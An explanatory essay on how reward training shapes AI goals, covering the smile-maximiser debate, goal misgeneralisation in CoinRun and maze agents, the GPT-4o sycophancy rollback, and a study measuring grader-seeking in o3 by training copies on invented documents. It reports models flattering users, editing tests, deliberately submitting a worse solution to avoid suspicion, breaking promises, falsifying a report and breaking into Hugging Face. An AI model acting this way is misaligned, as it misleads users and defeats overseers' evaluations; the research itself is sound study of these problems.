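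*Magical Categories* then supposes that Hibbard's machine has a perfect concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is more powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the machine need not be making a mistake. It can recognize that a wired face is not a happy one and still pursue the smile.

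Hibbard never accepted the argument about smileys, but he later conceded a different error. By 2008 he was proposing that machines value people's long-term life satisfaction, which is much closer to the goal than a smile. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledges that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. After that, he considered the dispute about smileys moot.

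Hibbard was right that a capable machine would know the difference between a smiley and a person, but as Yudkowsky argued, knowing the difference would not be enough. Both took for granted, however, that the machine would come to want whatever reinforced it.

### What reward does to a policy

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned this assumption with a new version of the smile machine. A person watches an agent through a webcam and presses a button to reward it whenever its activities make the person smile. Turner asked what the agent would want once it became generally intelligent. The usual answers were that it would seize the button or paralyse the person's face into a smile, but Turner thought both needed far more argument.

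Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains why. Many training methods adjust the policy after each action by a rule that is roughly

change in policy = learning rate × reward × the direction that makes that action more likely

Suppose the machine is equally likely to tell a joke or read out the weather, and a joke brings a smile worth 1. With a learning rate of 1, a standard version of this rule raises the chance of a joke from 50% to about 73%. The reward is only a multiplier in the calculation, so the machine need not have predicted it, wanted it or known that it existed.

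In a neural network, the update changes the computations that produced the joke. If the machine joked because a person was nearby, training is likely to strengthen the link between people and jokes. If it joked because it expected a reward, training may strengthen its interest in rewards. Turner thought that an agent early in training would mostly respond to the things in front of it. In the first version of the essay, Turner claimed that such methods always reinforce the computations that came before the reward, but later withdrew this claim as too strong. In the revised version, Turner claims that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

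Training selects agents for getting reward, but it need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making that their chief desire.

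An agent that later discovers its reward button might still not want to press it. In Turner's example, a robot that has learned to want rubbish in the bin can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that the rubbish would then stay on the floor. A person who values other things has a similar reason to avoid an addictive drug.

Turner expected the smile machine to develop a range of drives triggered by different situations, such as a drive to tell a joke when someone is near. He was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent whose settled values contain only familiar quantities, such as the number of happy people or the amount of reward. He still thought something would probably go wrong.

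In 2023, Turner restricted the argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the environment. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each possible action does pursue reward, because its designers built it to.

This boundary is hard to maintain, because direct methods can also produce an agent that follows reward. Suppose a network learns which of two levers gives a reward, and someone then swaps the levers. A network with no memory keeps choosing the old lever until further training changes it. A network that has a memory, sees its recent rewards and has trained through many swaps can change levers after about five failures, with no further training. The same method that gives the first network a habit teaches the second to follow the reward.

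Language models are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, and other researchers have started to measure it.

### A few simple goals or many habits

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that such an untidy mix of drives would survive training. He argued that training favours compact policies, because a policy that uses fewer of the network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings produce it. Suppose a network has 100 on-off parameters, and one policy fixes 20 of them while another fixes 30. The first policy leaves 2⁸⁰ possible settings and the second leaves 2⁷⁰, so a random search is 1,024 times as likely to find the first.

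A general ability to solve problems, together with a few simple goals, should take up less of the network than a separate rule for every situation. Wentworth guessed that even human values come from only a few dozen simple proxies. He thought the machine's goals could be smiles, button presses, or any other simple quantity that had correlated almost perfectly with the reward in training.

How well this argument holds depends on the training. If a machine only has to make people smile, a few rules about jokes may be more compact than a general planner, whose extra complexity is more useful when there are many different tasks. Planning also takes time, and a network that can perform only a limited number of steps before each action may do better with stored habits. Even a compact policy need not have a single goal, because one short rule could generate different goals in different situations.

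Unlike a blind search, real training starts from what the network already does, so an early habit can block a slightly better one. A new strategy that earns ten times as much reward will probably replace the old habit, but one that earns 1.1 times as much may not. It is also unclear whether neural networks favour policies that are simple in Wentworth's sense.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) puts these considerations into one framework. Training strengthens a motive if the behaviour it leads to earns reward, so three very different machines could do equally well. One wants reward, another wants long-term power and earns reward so that it will be put into use, and the third has a well-balanced mixture of narrow drives. The first two may have an advantage because they are simpler, and the third because it is faster.

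The variety of training tasks also affects which motives a machine develops. A machine with narrow drives will sometimes meet a task that none of them covers, even though it can predict what would earn reward there. Training then strengthens its more general motives. This pressure is weaker when a developer uses only a handful of reward functions, and one narrow drive for each function might be enough. The essay describes the disagreement between Turner and Wentworth but doesn't settle it, because it reports no measurements of these forces.

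### Six goals that fit the same training

Turner's webcam example illustrates the ambiguity. Suppose that during training, people look happy and smile exactly when they are happy, the trainer presses the button exactly when someone smiles, and every press sends a reward. The machine cannot yet touch anyone's face, the button or the training computer, but it can make people happy by telling jokes. The new situations in the table are invented, and each distinguishes one goal from the other five.

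| What the machine values | What it does in training | A new situation | What it does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happiness** | Tells jokes because people enjoy them | A listener smiles politely at every joke but would be happier alone. | It leaves the listener in peace. |
| **Looking happy** | Tells jokes because listeners then look and sound happy | A miserable actor offers to laugh and dance behind a mask. Nobody is at the button. | It accepts, though nobody is happy and no smile is visible. |
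| **Smiles** | Tells jokes because smiles follow | A device can hold a sobbing person's mouth in a smile. Nobody is at the button. | It uses the device. |
| **The button press** | Tells jokes because a press follows | Someone disconnects the button and leaves it within reach. | It presses the button. |
| **The reward signal** | Tells jokes because a reward follows | The machine gains access to the program that sets its reward. | It raises the number and ignores the button. |
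| **Nothing in particular: it has a bundle of habits** | Tells jokes because a person is near | At a funeral, it can tell that a joke will please nobody. | It tells a joke. |

In every training situation, the first five quantities are equal:

happiness = looking happy = smiles = presses = reward

A policy that maximizes any one of the five therefore maximizes them all, and the right habits produce the same jokes. A million more training sessions of the same kind would not distinguish between these six possibilities. Which one the machine ends up with depends on its initial network, the training method and the order in which it learned things, and it could value several at once.

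The trainer could add some of the new situations to the training. But to teach the machine about polite smiles, the trainer would have to know which smiles were only polite, and would then have a better measure of happiness than the smile. A trainer who cannot tell will reward the polite smiles too. The training data would then favour other goals over happiness, because a machine that left the polite listener in peace would earn less reward than one that went on joking. *The behavioral selection model* makes the general point that when the reward is flawed, the motive the developer intended does not earn the most reward. That motive may still survive if training stops before the machine learns to exploit the flaw.

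Experimenters have run tests like those in the table on small agents in mazes and the video game CoinRun. Commercial language models have also gone through something like smile training, on a much larger scale.

### Thumbs up for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

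OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are usually informative, since a thumbs-down tends to mean that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

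Invented numbers show how this can happen without any change in the main signal itself. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

flattering: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

The flattering answer scores higher when the main signal's weight drops below 40%. At 30%, for example, it scores 0.75 against 0.65.

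OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It decided to trust the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This is a case of divergence: users' approval went up while the quality of the advice went down. The trial with users was a poor check on the reward because it also measured approval. The expert testers were the closest thing OpenAI had to a separate measure of the goal. It is less certain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, since OpenAI published no experiment that removed only that signal.

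The episode also doesn't reveal what the model valued. It could have been pursuing approval, pursuing reward or repeating a style of answer that training had strengthened, and users would have read the same flattery in each case. The usual name for the behaviour, sycophancy, can obscure this uncertainty. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that the word implies an intention to win people's approval, yet researchers mostly measure sycophancy without involving people.

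### Where the flattery comes from

If models learn to flatter because approval earns reward, they should flatter much more after training on people's preferences than before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small language models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and after that it is trained on preferences. Three tests measured whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

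Before preference training began, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models probably copied much of their flattery from text and example answers, though some of the examples may have come from other models that had trained on approval. Later training could still matter, as it did for OLMo 3, which echoed users' opinions 80% of the time after imitating examples, 82% after preference training and 94% after a further round of reinforcement learning. None of this contradicts OpenAI's account, because these models did not go through the GPT-4o update or its mixture of rewards.

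Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. It examines three collections of human preferences of the kind that developers use for training. In one, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The other two had gaps of 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

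The bias also depended on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators from five countries, in a project about differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Approval is therefore a better indicator in some settings than in others.

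Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed the reward directly. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with models whose judge played these qualities down. After 1,000 steps, emphasising them had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and qualities picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models without any training. A model's flattery can therefore also vary with the text in its prompt.

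Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured approval and accuracy separately. They made four assistants by giving one language model different instructions, then tested how often each gave true answers while a simulated user argued for false ones. The assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, and the most sycophantic assistant 8.7%. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants then discussed policy with one of the assistants or used its feedback to revise emails.

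Participants found the most accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would push it away from accuracy. But participants did not rate the two sycophantic assistants significantly higher than the ordinary model. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either.

A developer who penalises every sign of sycophancy in a chatbot could also train away some of the warmth that people want. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people read conversations between users and chatbots and rated the chatbots' behaviour. Sycophancy was consistently linked with empathy, and people viewed some parts of it favourably and others unfavourably.

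## Which goal small trained agents pick up, and whether it lasts

Nobody can tell from its training whether a machine that tells jokes is pursuing happiness, pursuing smiles or has no particular goal. Researchers can settle part of the question by experimenting on small agents in video games. They train an agent in levels where the indicator and the goal always occur together, then separate the two and see which one the agent follows.

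### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points (10), so the reward matched exactly what the designers wanted. The agents learned to finish the levels. When the coin was somewhere else, they still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

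This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. It differs from a lack of skill, which would leave the agent stuck or dead. It also differs from the boat that circled a lagoon, because the boat scored highly on a faulty reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct one.

An agent that runs to the end of a level will pick up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it avoided more monsters and lava.

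"The end of the level" could mean the end wall or just the right-hand side, so Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could walk through the end wall. It reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the agent's value function, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different indicators, the rightward direction and the wall, instead of the coin.

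In another of their games, agents come closer to treating a means as an end. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed the reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

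### Moving the coin during training

The obvious remedy is to separate the indicator from the goal in some of the training levels. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that even agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training.

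Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose that a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner and ignores the cheese earns an average of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at the policy that pursues the indicator. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. If the share of levels that separate the indicator from the goal is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, training can produce a policy that pursues the indicator everywhere. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it does depends on the network and the training method.

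They then trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of these levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the indicator unless the share was about 10%. In the third, a share of about 1% was enough to prevent this. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't enough in every game.

A trainer could also search for the informative levels instead of waiting for them to turn up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a quantity called regret:

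regret = best reward achievable in the level − reward the agent earned

The corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere. A program that keeps choosing high-regret levels for training will therefore choose the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere, even if nobody has specified what the mouse has mistakenly learned. In the corner game, every version of this method worked with a 1% share of such mazes, at which ordinary training still failed. The most capable version also made altered copies of useful levels and used the best possible score for each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

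Knowing the best possible score is a large advantage that a trainer would not usually have. When the method had to estimate that score from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. In levels with few chests, agents seldom earned a high reward by luck, so the program underestimated how much more they could have earned. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels, so it would not help a trainer who, for example, cannot tell a polite smile from a happy one.

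### Colour, shape and luck

An agent may choose consistently for a reason other than the apparent one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and reached a different explanation (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent that finds the yellow line by looking for green will later notice the yellow gem and miss the red line, so an onlooker would say that it likes yellow.

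When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one both was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

The grids only partly explained the agents' choices. How strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between a yellow gem and a red line. But the arbitrary way an agent happened to detect its target clearly mattered too, and testing only one trained agent would not have revealed this.

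### One goal after another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's earlier goal when it trains on a new one. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object could be black, red or blue, and its shape could be a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes 12 possible goals.

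Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Each test maze contained two objects. A new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, so there were 24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes. These 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so they could have behaved erratically.

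In fact their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players have ratings, and assumed that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores like these can fit an agent's choices only if an agent that prefers crosses to rings, and rings to diamonds, also prefers crosses to diamonds. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's favourite in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure covers almost 300 agents because it includes others that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

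The scores also showed that the agents had generally learned to rely more on shape than on colour when choosing. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses responded more to crosses than to red, but one trained on red diamonds responded more to red. The yellow-line agent's apparent preference for colour may be due to its different network and to how yellow appears in the three grids.

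Features that an agent learned to value in the first stage of training kept much of their value after the second stage. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. The same was true on average of the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

When the goals did share a feature, the value an agent had already learned interfered with learning the new one. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on red crosses from the start. It could already find the new object by its colour, so learning the shape would have helped it little. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change what an agent ended up valuing, though Brown and Young saw no strong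 effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

### A model from animal learning

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It gives each colour and shape a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object as a whole reaches a target. In the simplest case, where every feature is equally easy to learn,

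increase for each feature = (target − current value of the object) ÷ 2

Suppose the target is 1 and all values start at 0. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 0.5 each. If the next goal is a blue cross, it starts at 0.5 because it is blue, and blue and cross split the remaining 0.5, gaining 0.25 each. If the first goal had been a red diamond, the blue cross would have started at 0, and cross would have gained 0.5. The table gives the final values.

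| Order of training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue diamond, then blue cross** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Red diamond, then blue cross** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Blue cross, then blue diamond** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The model predicts that the agent in the first row will prefer a black diamond to a black cross, although the agent was last trained on a cross.

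The model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory in which an animal learns about a signal only to the extent that the food that follows it is surprising. An animal that already expects food after a light will learn little about a tone that later comes on with the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and the same thing happens to the cross in the first row.

In the full model, features can gain value at different rates, and training on one feature can affect another. When the model is fitted, crosses gain value about twice as fast as red, and diamonds a little more slowly than red. This matches the different preferences of the agents trained on red crosses and those trained on red diamonds.

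The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents together, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. It correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 79% to 88% of pairs, depending on how Brown and Young treated trials in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only an agent's latest goal was right for 72% to 77% of pairs. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so the order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

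Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so an individual case such as the red-diamond agent could be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more reliable, but they all come from one kind of network in one kind of maze.

It is also not very surprising that early values persist. An agent that had moved on from blue diamonds to red crosses met no more blue diamonds until the test, so nothing penalised it for still valuing them. In the simple version of the model, training on a red cross does not change the values of blue and diamond. They fall only if an object with those features appears as an unrewarded distraction. Similarly, a rat's interest in a light that signals food would probably last if the light never came on without food.

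### Why an early goal might stay

*Value Formation*, a speculative essay, proposes another reason, besides a lack of correction, that a learned goal can persist. At first an agent may know too little about the world to represent whatever determines its reward, but it can still learn to control things that lie between its actions and the reward. Early humans, for example, wanted food without knowing anything about genes. By the time the agent can represent the reward itself, it has many working habits built around these intermediate causes.

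Switching to the reward would then mean giving up skills that the agent cannot explain to itself and so cannot rebuild at once. The essay assumes that training makes only small changes, each of which must improve performance immediately. Such training would build on the old habits even if a fresh start would eventually do better. The essay reports no experiment, so this is conjecture. CoinRun fits it loosely, since running right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin, but Langosco and colleagues did not test whether the agents learned to run right first.

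A calculation by the research group Geodesic supports part of the idea. In its toy model, each behaviour has a number that determines how likely it is, and training changes that number by

learning rate × probability of the behaviour × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose an agent with a softmax policy runs for the end of the level 20% of the time, goes for the coin 10% of the time, and otherwise does something useless. Both useful behaviours get a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.3. With a learning rate of 1, the expected policy-gradient update raises the logit for running to the end by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the logit for going for the coin by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Running for the end was twice as likely as going for the coin before the update, and is about 2.15 times as likely after it. This ratio keeps growing with further training, although the two behaviours are equally good.

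If going for the coin earned even slightly more, it would eventually replace the other behaviours, provided that training used exact averages and ran long enough. In practice, training relies on samples, and a better behaviour that an agent rarely tries may stay rare for a long time. The toy model therefore supports the claim that training is slow to replace habits, but not the stronger claim that it would never replace them. The model also has only one task and three behaviours, and Geodesic warns that it does not prove that language models learn this way.

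### What a pattern of choice can show

When Brown and Young say that an agent values crosses, they mean that it tends to go to them. That tendency could come from a plan, a stored estimate of reward or a fixed response to certain pixels.

Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish pursuing a goal from merely carrying out a routine. Their definition compares how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were trying to reach a particular place with how likely it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went to the goal's old position. When an agent got lost after its starting point had moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. It also identifies only where the agent was heading, not whether it was heading there for the place's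 own sake or for what the place once led to.

The agents that hoarded keys behaved like the door-lover, who still opens the car door after the chocolate has sold out. But this does not establish that keys had terminal value for them. They were not learning during the test, and their networks had no memory, so unlike a rat in the same position, they could not have discovered that the extra keys were useless. Researchers could resume training with more keys than the agents needed and see whether the hoarding stopped, although, as with the rats, stopping would not rule out terminal value.

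## Language models that pursue what their grader rewards

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning need a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's answers. The grader may be a second model that judges essays or a program that runs tests on code. The developers want good essays and working code, and they use the grader's score as an indicator of both. A language model's training data usually includes a good deal of text about how people train language models. Unlike an agent in a maze, the model can therefore infer that a grader probably exists and guess what it rewards.

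Turner argued in 2022 that training by reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Researchers can now test this on language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked an unfinished version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model gave an even number.

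### Behaving well for the sake of the score

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the paper, separates the two with four examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

| | The model reasons about what earns reward | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It does something unintended that earns a high reward** | It concludes that writing the expected test answers into its code will score higher, and does so. | The boat in CoastRunners circles a lagoon for points, with no concept of a grader. |
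| **It behaves as intended** | It considers writing in the answers, but expects a grader to catch this and solves the task properly. | It solves the task without thinking about reward. |

A model that avoids cheating because it expects a grader to notice may write the same code as one that never considered cheating. Their behaviour differs only when they believe the grader is absent, is easy to fool or rewards something the developers do not want.

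More varied training may not help either. It helped in CoinRun because running right no longer earned the reward, but a reward-seeking model would adapt to any such change by pursuing whatever the new tasks reward. As long as the model guesses the grader's preferences correctly, training doesn't penalise it for caring about them.

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers offers some evidence of reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two unfinished versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so they must have taken some of those actions without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues also collect similar signs from other companies' models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution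 because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never wrote about grading. However, a model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval.

A more direct test would be to tell the model in its prompt what the grader rewards and see whether the model does it. But capable models can recognize this as a test. One model in these experiments sided with users against the grader described in the prompt because it predicted that graders would reward this.

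### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To test whether a model follows its grader, researchers have to change what it believes the grader wants without making it suspicious. Højmark and colleagues did this by training models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a false statement as fact. Earlier research had found that models come to use such statements much as they use real knowledge.

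If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of code and starts to write in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. Changing one belief is therefore not enough to show which goal the model is pursuing. The team ran into this problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

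The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else:

1. The researchers choose a harmless point of style. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. They describe a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A language model expands this into about 4,600 documents for each side. The documents say what each side prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so the trained model cannot simply copy the behaviour.
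3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops

The table shows what this would reveal about three imaginary models.

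| | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the grader** | 95% | 5% | +90 points |
| **Follows users** | 5% | 95% | −90 points |
| **Has its own style** | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The team used three points of style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which they expected to matter least. They usually reported the gap in log-odds, log(rate ÷ (1 − rate)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

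They checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. Starting from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download, they trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already leaned that way, and training had not moved it far enough towards users to reverse this. The versions also learned their preferences from fairly few examples, so the method's success with them does not guarantee that it can detect a preference acquired over a long training run.

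### What the test found

The main experiment used four copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 further copies of each, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so o3 was not just becoming more responsive to anything it read in the documents. Højmark and colleagues also found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning in the later copies accounted for the change. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, and was smaller and less certain on two of the other sets of tasks.

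A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two roles. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

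| | When it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The documents do not seem to have taught the late model to lie, because it had broken the promise about as often before it read any of them. The large change came when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. That copy would have scored excellently on an ordinary honesty test, although the leadership in its documents wanted it to finish the task. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

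The team then tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the second model had internalised the training less. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so both models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

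The measure might therefore serve as a warning during training. If the gap suddenly widens, the grader may have started to reward something that the model itself can identify as unintended by the developers. Nobody has yet shown that the warning would come early enough to help.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, whose developers have released copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times, warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either.

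The evidence for growth during training therefore comes from a single run of a single model, tested mostly on short coding tasks. Meinke nevertheless thinks that most current models are reward-seekers. He points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded this act, so the agents must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. The evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, which fits his account. His account is still an interpretation of one incident, whereas the comparison of two copies is an experiment.

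### Reward as an end or as a means

These results do not show that any model values reward for its own sake. A model might instead seek the grader's approval because a high score protects something else it values, for example by preventing its developers from changing it. Both kinds of model change their behaviour when they come to believe that the grader rewards something different. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

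For a language model, the equivalent of stopping a rat's food would be to convince the model that its score no longer has any effect, either on its training or on whether anyone uses it. A model that wanted the score only as a means should then lose interest in it. But the model would have to believe what it was told, and one that thinks a great deal about graders may well suspect that this is another test.

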